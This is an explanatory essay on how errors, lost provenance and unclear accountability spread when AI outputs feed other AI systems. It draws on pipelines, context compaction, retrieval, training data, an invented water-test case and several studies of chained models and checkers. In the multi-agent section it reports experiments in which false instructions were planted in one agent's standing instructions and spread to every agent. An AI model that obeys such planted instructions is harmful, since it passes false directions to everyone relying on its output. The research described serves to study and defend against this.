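# How errors and accountability propagate when AI text feeds other AI systems

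## What happens when one AI system's text becomes another's input?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so one model can work directly from what another wrote. Much software now relies on this. For example, one model summarizes a document, a second drafts a letter from the summary, and a third checks the letter against a list of rules. Later steps then build on any mistake in the first text. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cascading failure" for cases where a system stores an intermediate text based on weak evidence, then feeds it to another tool or uses it to justify a decision, and the early error compounds. Whether errors usually grow along the way, or sometimes shrink, has to be tested by experiment.

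People also sign these texts, websites publish them and search tools fetch them, so a mistake that began in one company's product can turn up in another's after passing through several organisations.

### How a model treats its input

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program calls a model by sending it a sequence of tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same input can give different outputs. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same six web pages ten times, asked each time for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, and got ten different answers.

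A model relies on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its context (the text it receives as input). The context doesn't separately record how reliable each passage is, so a figure from a laboratory instrument and a figure that another model made up arrive as the same kind of tokens. A model can discount a passage that carries a warning or conflicts with what it learned in training. But someone has to have added the warning, and for many ordinary facts, such as the lead content of one town's water last Tuesday, the model learned nothing in training that could conflict with a false figure.

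A hallucination is a statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. As Xia and colleagues point out, models write fluently even when a request is vague or outside what they know, so a hallucination is hard to recognize from its wording.

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input so that it can answer from them. Developers gave chatbots web search partly to reduce hallucinations, and retrieval lets a chatbot cite pages that a user can check. But the answer also depends on the quality of those pages, so it can match its source exactly and still be false because the source is false.

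Provenance is the record of where a text came from and how it has changed since, but it does not show that the text is true. OpenAI describes its provenance tools as a way to give people more context about where content came from, which is a much narrower promise than accuracy.

### Four routes from one system to another

AI text reaches another system most directly through a hand-off in a pipeline, a fixed sequence of model calls in which each call uses text from an earlier one. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents to real users. (An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests.) Sixteen of the 20 had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and some pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. One pipeline prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians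 by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. In the paper's survey of practitioners, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which still leaves room for many hand-offs that nobody sees.

A typical request probably doesn't pass through a long pipeline. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined records from more than a thousand customers for its *State of AI Engineering*, with data running to March 2026. It found that 59% of requests to agent applications made a single service call and only 18% made three or more. Both samples are limited, since Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and Datadog's customers lean towards heavy users of cloud services. The two sources also measured different things, since the interviews cover how teams design a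 system and the records cover what one request sets off.

On the second route, the sender and the receiver are the same agent at different times. As an agent works, its history of messages, files and results grows until it no longer fits the context window. The agent's software then replaces the history with something shorter, a step developers call compaction. Usually the model writes a summary and the agent continues from that. The full record often stays in storage, and *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why the agent does not go back to it for every query. Summarising an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. So widely used agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor carry the summary forward, and the next summary builds on the last.

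How often compaction happens depends on how long people let agents run. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, logged 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. They found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. The summary is new AI text and can contain errors like any other. *Wait...what was I doing?*, a November 2026 case analysis of coding agents, adds that a summary restates the agent's state in another voice, which can change what looks settled. A plausible summary may also keep the agent from checking the source again. In tests reported in *CliffCompaction* (2026), agents reopened files several times more per task after compaction methods that simply deleted old material, whereas a summary gave them little apparent reason to do so.

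The third route is the open web, where someone publishes AI text and a search assistant later retrieves it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI writing. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran a detector over the pages that the answers cited. It flagged about 16% of them (3,056 of 19,154), ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. These shares are more likely too low than too high, because the detector missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from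 sites that journalists had already identified as AI-written.

An assistant's answer may end up on a web page, which another assistant may then retrieve. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) call this loop "epistemic recursion" in *Towards an Agent-First Web* and worry that it will gradually detach web content from anything a person has checked.

Training is the fourth route, and it can be deliberate or accidental. In the deliberate form, a developer uses existing models to write training text for a new one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, lists data generated by three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but does not give their share of the training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the open model Trinity Large, whose training mix was 20 trillion tokens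 and whose developers generated more than 8 trillion tokens of AI-written text while preparing the data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a family of small models trained entirely on AI-written text, which their developers derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

AI text can enter training data by accident. OpenAI's summary also lists text from Common Crawl, the archive in which Visokay and colleagues found so much AI writing. A developer who trains on recent web pages will take in AI text unless a filter removes it.

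Errors are harder to trace when they pass through training than through a hand-off, a compaction or a retrieval. In those three cases, the mistaken sentence is in some model's input, and a log may preserve it. After training, the sentence's influence is spread across the model's weights. Druck and Smith note that a model answering without web search cannot attribute its answer to a particular training document, so a person tracing an inherited mistake has no citation to follow.

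### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the numbers. A laboratory tests a town's drinking water and reports 1.5 micrograms of lead per litre. The legal limit, for the purposes of the story, is 10. Five parties then handle the result:

1. **The summariser company** runs a tool that shortens laboratory reports for the regional water agency. The tool loses the decimal point and writes 15.
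2. **The briefing company** runs a second tool, which drafts the agency's weekly briefing from those summaries. It copies the 15 and, since 15 is more than 10, adds that the water exceeds the limit.
3. **The official** responsible for water quality at the agency reads the briefing, finds it clear and signs it without opening the laboratory report. The agency puts it online.
4. **The news site** has a model summarise the briefing and publishes the summary as an article.
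5. **The search company** runs an assistant. A resident asks whether the water is safe, and the assistant retrieves the article and replies that lead stands at 15 micrograms per litre, above the limit.

The laboratory made no mistake, and its report, with the correct figure, stays in the agency's files throughout.

Of the five texts, only the summary contradicts its source. It is a clear hallucination, since the report gives the figure as 1.5. The briefing matches the summary, the article matches the briefing, and the assistant's reply matches the article. A checker who compared each text with the one just before it would find only the summary's error and would pass every later text, including the new false statement that the water exceeds the limit.

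The first hand-off also loses information about the model's uncertainty. When the summariser's model wrote 15, it may have given 1.5 nearly as high a probability, but only the figure reaches the briefing tool. Xia and colleagues treat this as a general hazard, in which later human oversight cannot restore a signal of uncertainty once it is lost between two technical components. The official could have discovered the error by reading the laboratory report, but not by reading the briefing more carefully.

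The story includes two of the four routes: the pipeline hand-off from the first tool to the second, and the retrieval of the article at the end. The other two could easily occur as well. If the agency also used a long-running agent to plan its inspections, compaction might reduce the whole matter to "lead above limit" in that agent's memory. If a crawler collected the article, the figure could enter a future model's training data.

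### Falsehood, lost origin and lost accountability

The resident's answer is false. The resident also cannot see that the number passed through a summariser and a briefing tool, so its origin is at least partly lost. It is also unclear who should have to explain the mistake, correct it or pay for its consequences, since all five parties contributed to it and four of them can point to someone earlier. How the law would divide responsibility among them is a different question. The false answer, the lost origin and the unclear responsibility are separate failures, and a small change to the case can remove one without removing the others.

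Suppose the briefing still prints 15, but now carries the official's signature and the note "machine summary of laboratory report 212". The false figure is then the only fault, because its origin is clear, anyone can open report 212 and find 1.5, and the official has to correct the briefing.

Suppose the summariser copies 1.5 correctly, and the briefing gives the figure without mentioning a laboratory report or any software. The figure is true and the official is accountable for it, but a reader cannot trace it. This doesn't matter until the reader finds a different figure on another site and has to decide which to believe.

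In the third variation, the figure is a correct 1.5, and every page links back to the one before it, all the way to the laboratory. But the official has stopped signing briefings because the software is so reliable, the news site labels its summaries as automatic and disclaims their accuracy, and the search company's terms tell users to verify everything themselves. Nobody takes responsibility for the number, and because it is right, nobody notices. The lack of accountability matters even when there is no error to answer for, because the arrangement was in place before anyone knew whether the number would be right, and it would be the same if the decimal point were lost.

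Researchers' measurements need the same care, since most of the figures for the web measure whether AI wrote the text, not whether it is accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that 16% of cited sources were AI-written, but they note that AI-generated content is not necessarily of low quality. In *It's All Training*, models trained only on AI-written text stated facts with high precision for their size, which the developers credit to having tied the text to real Wikipedia passages. Human authors also make errors, such as dropping a decimal point.

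These failures make one another worse, but they need different remedies. A false figure is harder to catch once its origin is lost, and an injured party who cannot find out which system introduced an error will struggle to say who is responsible for it. A fact-checker who corrects the article's 15 to 1.5 does not show where the 15 came from. A flawless provenance record would show that the news site's model wrote the article on a certain date from a certain briefing, but it would not correct the figure. The official's signature gives the resident someone to complain to, even though the official never compared the briefing with the laboratory's report.

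## Do errors grow or shrink as text passes from model to model?

Suppose each stage of a pipeline makes a mistake in 5% of cases. A four-stage pipeline then makes no mistakes with probability 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so 18.5% of the final texts contain an error. With n stages and an error rate of e, the share with an error is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which reaches 64% after twenty stages at the same 5% rate. People often use this arithmetic to argue that long pipelines cannot be reliable.

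The argument assumes that stages fail independently and no stage repairs an earlier mistake. Independence is doubtful when every stage calls the same model. If all four stages failed on the same 5% of documents, only 5% of the final texts would be wrong.

Shared weaknesses lower the total in that case, but they are harmful when a developer relies on one model to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three models, each wrong 5% of the time, vote on an answer. If they err independently, the majority is wrong at most 0.7% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in systems that treat agreement between agents as evidence of correctness even though the agents share a base model or similar prompts.

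### Adding repair to the arithmetic

Now let a stage repair mistakes as well as make them. Call q the share of claims that are wrong when they reach a stage. The stage repairs a wrong claim with chance c and spoils a correct one with chance e. Afterwards the wrong share is

q′ = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)e

where q(1 − c) counts the wrong claims that stay wrong and (1 − q)e counts the correct claims that the stage spoils. With e = 0.05 and c = 0.2, a pipeline that starts from a correct source has 5% of its claims wrong after one stage, then 8.75%, 11.6% and 13.7%. The share levels off at 20%, where a stage repairs as many claims as it spoils. In general this balance point is e/(e + c). If c is zero, the formula turns back into the compounding argument and the balance point is 100%.

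| After stage | No repair | Repair (c = 0.2) | Repair (c = 0.2), poor first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 8.75% | 35% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.6% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The right-hand column applies the same later stages to a first draft with 40% of its claims wrong, and there the error rate falls. The same stages can therefore move a draft's error rate toward the balance point from either side.

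The formula is still crude because it assumes every wrong claim is equally easy to repair. It also leaves out claims that a stage deletes and errors that cause new ones, as when the misplaced decimal point led the briefing tool to add that the water exceeded the legal limit.

### Chains that review a draft

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) comes closest to measuring e and c directly. The experiment used 673 multiple-choice questions on Python programming, formal logic and standardised exams, and counted a wrong letter as an error. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the planner's proposal, and a critic saw both answers and gave the final one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the three roles in eight combinations.

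| Questions | Planner, executor, critic | Wrong after planner | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 40.5% | 9.1% |
| Exams | GPT-4o in all roles | 40.5% | 22.8% |
| Logic | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| Logic | GPT-4o in all roles | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Logic | Gemini in all roles | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Logic | Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 15.2% | 16.3% |

The planner figures pool all the chains that a model opened. Poor first answers improved a lot when stronger models followed, while good ones barely changed. The rise in the last row is three questions out of 283, too few to show that weaker reviewers made answers worse. On the logic questions, three calls to GPT-4o ended with as many wrong answers as the first call had produced, as one would expect if a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

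In each of the six pairings of a model with a later role, the model repaired more answers than it spoiled. Claude as executor had the widest margin, with a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25%. Claude as critic had the lowest ratio of repair to harm, at 3.04% to 1.90%. These rates seem to be shares of all questions, because a 10% chance of repairing each wrong answer could not have brought 40.5% down to 9.1%. They also correspond to whole numbers of questions only on the exam set. If they describe that set, Claude as executor repaired 79 of about 160 wrong answers and spoiled 2 of about 630 right ones. That puts c near 0.5 and e near 0.003, far better than in the worked example.

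Those values would give a balance point below 1%, but no chain on the exam questions came near it. A likely reason is that c falls along the chain, because reviewers fix the easy mistakes first and the ones left are those they tend to miss.

Barrak also credits a structured hand-off, in which each stage passes on its answer in a fixed, validated format, with gains of up to 36 percentage points over a simple pipeline. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6% correct, was on the Python questions with Claude in all three roles. But in the structured version, Claude as planner had already answered 96.1% of those questions correctly before any hand-off, compared with 53.5% when it answered alone. Most of the gain came from the first call, perhaps because of a clearer prompt or answer format, so it is weak evidence of how errors travel.

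Open-ended text is harder to score. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics such as vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, had a language model judge them too, and combined the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which can't be read as a percentage of false claims. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

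Factual accuracy, measured separately as agreement with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores can fall together because a model can lower its hallucination score by saying less. In the water case, a briefing that dropped the lead figure would get a better hallucination score than one that printed 15, though the resident would learn nothing about lead. When the researchers followed claims from one answer to the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that persisted and 7.3% as errors that grew worse. Later models deleted another 11.4% and distorted or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been true.

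Part of the improvement also comes from the choice of the last model. In the main runs, each model's average score equals the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. Jamshidi and colleagues then tried all six orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, whereas GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first. Reviewing earlier answers therefore improved GPT-5.3's score by roughly 0.09, and the rest of the 0.15 drop probably comes from ending with a model that scores lower on this measure.

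In both experiments, the later stages had two advantages. They could see the original question, and a model may know the answer to such a question from training. A briefing tool that receives only a summary of one laboratory report has neither advantage, and its c for a wrong lead figure may be close to zero.

### How the agents are connected

Many systems are not simple chains. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study covered 260 configurations with equal total budgets, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results. Members of a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team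 has both a coordinator and direct exchanges between members.

Later papers cite the finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These factors estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each system's log, rather than how much more often teams fail. On average, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% (about 1.2 times as often), and centralised teams on 53.7% (practically the same as one agent). When Kim and colleagues used the amplification factor alongside other measures to predict success, its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.658).

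A short derivation also shows why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that independently err on separate subtasks with probability p, where the whole task fails if any error survives. Without checks, the failure probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. A coordinator that catches each error with probability d reduces p to p(1 − d), so for small p the unchecked team fails about 1/(1 − d) times as often as the checked one. The paper compares its theory with the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4, about 3.9, which would require the coordinator to catch roughly 74% of errors. But under this theory a team's failure rate is at most n times the error rate of one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents.

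The evidence still supports a more modest benefit from checking. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams, whose agents worked separately, made 4.6% more. The effect on performance depended heavily on the kind of task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, they did 50.3% worse, and independent teams did 70.0% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to coordination, which used up a fixed budget that a single agent could devote to the task.

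Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the share of agents in a group that come to repeat or rely on a particular false claim. They call it false consensus when that share stays above a set threshold for several rounds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that agents may reach false consensus by shifting towards what the others appear to believe, as well as through shared weaknesses.

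In the model that Xie and colleagues propose, an agent that relies on the claim drops it in each round with probability δ. An agent that does not yet rely on it picks it up with probability β from each such agent whose output it reads. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ(A) > δ, where A is a matrix of who reads whom and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which grows as agents feed back into one another more densely. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents who all read each other, and 2 for a coordinator exchanging messages with four workers. For a one-way chain it is 0, so the condition is never met, although a false claim can still travel down the whole chain. The criterion therefore suits groups that talk in rounds, and the step-by-step formula with e and c works better for a pipeline.

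The researchers fitted β and δ by planting a random codeword and checking which agents repeated it. In a chain, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005. The low δ does not show that agents fail to correct errors, because a meaningless codeword contains no error to correct.

They tested an actual false claim in six popular frameworks for building agent systems, with three or four agents in each. They wrote an outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on it, even though the teams included reviewers, and in the sixth 89.2% did. This near-total spread is better evidence about false instructions than about stray mistakes, because an agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message instead, it reached the final output in close to 0% of runs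 in most settings. The clear exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%.

Where the error started mattered just as much. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim planted in the coordinator spread to every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that central checking helps. A coordinator can stop a worker's error before the other agents see it, but every agent reads the coordinator's output and no agent reviews it.

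### When errors grow and when they shrink

Chains of models tend to correct errors when the first draft is poor, when later stages can see the question or the source, and when the answer is easy to check. Kim and colleagues found that checking reduced factual errors most on financial analysis, by 31.4%, which they credit to that task's structured numerical outputs. Chains tend to amplify errors when the first draft is already good, when later stages see only the text passed to them, or when the mistake is in instructions that every agent follows.

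An error is also more likely to survive if it enters late. With c = 0.2, a mistake made at stage one of four has a 51% chance of surviving the three remaining reviews, while a mistake made at stage four is never reviewed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern within the reasoning of single models in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They inserted errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems and let the model continue. Late errors spoiled the final answer more often, and models often recovered from early ones. The models were small, and each was continuing its own reasoning instead of reading another model's text, so the result supports the pattern but doesn't show how strong it is across hand-offs.

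Averages can hide rare but large jumps. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, studied two conversational systems in commercial use and measured how much each stage's output changed when its input changed. They counted any change, right or wrong. On average, four links in one system damped changes and two amplified them slightly. On the two amplifying links, most changes shrank, but between 12% and 23% grew by more than half, some about sevenfold. Often a single different word in a search query had led the system to retrieve different documents. On some links of the other system, changes grew as much as ninefold on average. A similar jump occurred in the water case, where the summariser wrote 15 instead of 1.5, putting the figure above the legal limit of 10 and reversing the briefing's conclusion. Had it written 2, the briefing would have been slightly off but its conclusion still right.

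Any of these rates may differ for current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the team experiments used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even the chains that began with GPT-5.3 ended with an older model. Newer models probably spoil fewer correct claims and repair more wrong ones, which would lower the balance point, but they also write better first drafts, so an extra stage has less to repair. Kim and colleagues found a related effect in their teams, where adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They measured finished tasks under a fixed budget, so the 45% is not a threshold for errors in a text, but the result suggests that better models alone do not make a longer chain worthwhile.

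## Why are passed-on errors harder to catch, and where should checks go?

Errors that pass through a pipeline are hard to catch largely because of what the hand-off leaves out. In the water case, the briefing tool received a summary that gave the lead level as 15 micrograms per litre. That value was possible, the sentence read well, and the tool had been told to write a briefing from the summary. A person given the same page and instructions would probably have copied the figure too.

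### What a later stage has to go on

Most stages have some job other than checking. A model that follows instructions well, when told to write a letter, table or briefing, will produce one from whatever text it receives. This can put the more obedient model at a disadvantage. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes a test from the MAS-FIRE study in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. Systems built on GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while those built on the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. The gap mostly reflects obedience, because the researchers had told the agents to be credulous. But an ordinary prompt such as "write the briefing from the summary below" is a mild version of the same instruction.

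Models notice errors more often when the text seems to come from somebody else. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed on average to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in other text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), nine models flagged the same wrong claim, word for word, more often when its label marked it as coming from outside. A separate checking call therefore has an advantage over asking a model to check its own work. However, models often worked out the right answer without mentioning that the claim was wrong. If the briefing tool had silently corrected the 15 to 1.5, the briefing would have been right, but the summary with the 15 would have stayed in the agency's files for the next tool to use.

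A stage that sees only the text passed to it can check whether that text is consistent and plausible, and the summary's figure of 15 is both. If the stage also had the laboratory report, it would only have to compare two numbers. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), five models were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases when they saw only a misled agent's report, and in none of 780 cases when they had the source record.

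As in the water case, the hand-off also drops the first model's uncertainty. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a well-formed sentence or data field makes a figure look more reliable than it is, which they call confidence laundering. When they passed an uncertainty signal along with the text, overconfidence at the next stage fell in every model they tested.

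They also compared kinds of signal. They sampled several answers to each question from a small model, Qwen-1.5B, and measured its uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. A signal from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) captured more of that uncertainty than a numerical score or a verbal hedge. Few developers could use such a signal today, since companies that rent out models rarely expose activations and a different model may be unable to use them. Scores and hedges are easier to pass on but lose detail. Xia and colleagues note that systems often produce a signal for each token and then use it to decide about a whole response. Doubt about one decimal point would barely change an average over a 500-word summary.

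### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers often give the checking to another model. As with the vote of three models, its agreement is worth little if both models fail on the same claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both models accept:

s = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. That share rises to 2.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 2.9% at 0.36. It can't exceed 5%, because the checker accepts only 5% of false claims.

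Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which average 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its activations. Mixing families helped little. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with a second way of reading the activations, the mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer probably gains more from choosing an accurate checker than from choosing one made by another company.

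Greater accuracy doesn't make models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. This overlap grew with accuracy. When models graded one another, they overrated weaker models because they marked answers that repeated their own mistakes as correct.

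More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, because when all three models correctly disagree with a wrong label, the test counts it as a shared error.

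Larger panels run into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine older models from seven families classify pairs of sentences. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered 98.4% correctly. These models relied on what they had learned in training or on plausibility. A check against a source relies less on either, since it compares two texts.

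### One false figure through four stages

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher stage extracts figures from company filings, an analyst stage calculates yearly changes and ratios, a writer stage produces 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer stage checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later stage receives only the text from the stage before it, so only the researcher has access to the filings.

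Their example concerns Boeing, whose cost of goods sold (what a company spends to produce what it sells) was $63.1 billion. The researcher writes $71.2 billion instead. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise on the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned.

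The example's numbers imply that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion. Using the true figure, the cost fell by about 4%, so the report has the direction wrong as well as the amount. A reader could have found the original error by looking up one line in one filing. Checking the 8.3% takes two years' figures and a calculation, and no single filing can confirm or refute the sentence about supply chains. The example is probably an illustration, not a test item, because it changes the cost by 12.8% and the experiment changed amounts by at least 15%.

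Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a test set with known answers about real company filings. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's texts, two or three per question, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They used GPT-4o-mini for all four stages. They then searched each stage's text for the false figures in two ways, using GPT-4o as a judge without access to the right answers and a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values.

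| Text searched | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both rates fell most at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations. Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's texts to four other models, which found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the false figures. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. A profit margin that is off by ten points often looks odd, but a large company could easily have spent $71 billion or $63 billion. A stronger model may be better at spotting figures that are abnormal for an industry, but it can't determine from the text alone which of two normal amounts is true.

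In another experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it with no checks, with the number matcher applied once after the reviewer, and with the matcher applied at each of the three hand-offs, where it marked wrong figures and passed a correction to the next stage. The false figure was still in the final report in 60.7% of cases without checks, 58.4% with the single check and 16.2% with checks at every hand-off. The share of reports with no false figure left was 18.6%, 20.0% and 68.6%, respectively. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

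### Testing the comparison

By design, the end check ran after the last stage, so no later stage could act on what it found, and a false figure stayed in the report even if the check flagged it. The 2.3-point difference between 58.4% and 60.7% is therefore probably variation between runs.

The same variation affects the reported loss of quality from checking. Singh and Pawar had the reports scored from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, and they compare 3.93 for the version with checks at every hand-off with 4.44 for the version with an end check. But reports from the unchecked pipeline, which should be just as good as those from the end-check version, scored 4.16. The reports checked at every hand-off were 0.23 below that, a smaller gap than the 0.28 between the two versions that should have been equal.

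So the experiment shows that correcting errors early is far better than not correcting them, but not that an early check beats a late one that can hold back a report or return it for revision. In the GPT-4o-mini pipeline, the number matcher still found 67.1% of the false figures after the last stage, so a late check that could block or return reports might have stopped many of them.

The program also checked each figure against reference values that came with the test set. A real pipeline has no such values, so someone has to build a step that finds the right line in the right filing and matches its year and units before any figure can be compared. That step will introduce errors too.

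The paper's formula also underestimates how many errors survive. Singh and Pawar report that the check after the researcher caught 75.4% of errors, the check after the analyst 51.7% and the check after the writer 10.7%. They multiply the shares that escaped, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, and predict that 10.6% of errors survive. This is valid only if each rate covers just the errors that earlier checks missed. In that case the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of errors, but they caught 76.9%, or 266 of 346.

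The individual rates also match counts of 261, 179 and 37 out of all 346 errors. The reported confidence intervals fit these counts too. The interval for the 51.7% runs about five points either way, and it would run about eleven if the analyst's check had covered only the 85 errors that the earlier check missed. The rates therefore cover all the errors, and the product formula does not hold. The check at the first hand-off caught 261 errors, and the two later checks together added only five new ones. The program had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 figures flagged in the analyst's text, and they were still there.

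The share of false figures still present in each stage's text, in the Gemini pipeline, helps to explain this:

| Text | No checks | Checks at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Final report | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Prose seems to make false figures harder to find, but much less than Singh and Pawar's numbers suggest. They read the 10.7% detection rate for the writer's text as evidence that prose hides nearly 90% of errors from a late check, but only 24.6% of the false figures were still in that text when the check ran. Dividing each detection rate by the share of false figures still present gives about 78% for the researcher's text, 74% for the analyst's and 43% for the writer's.

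This also casts doubt on the fall in the judge's detection rate from 72.0% to 50.9%, because those rates cover all 346 errors too. Even without checks, 39.3% of the false figures had disappeared from the Gemini pipeline by the final report. If the GPT-4o-mini pipeline lost figures in a similar way, some of the errors the judge missed were no longer there to find.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize the first hand-off, but most of the false figures were still in the analyst's text after that check, and the biggest drop came after the next one. They didn't test the first check alone, so the value of the repeated warnings is unknown. Passing on a correction also didn't always get the right figure into the report. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the false figure disappeared and left a gap.

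### Showing a later stage the source again

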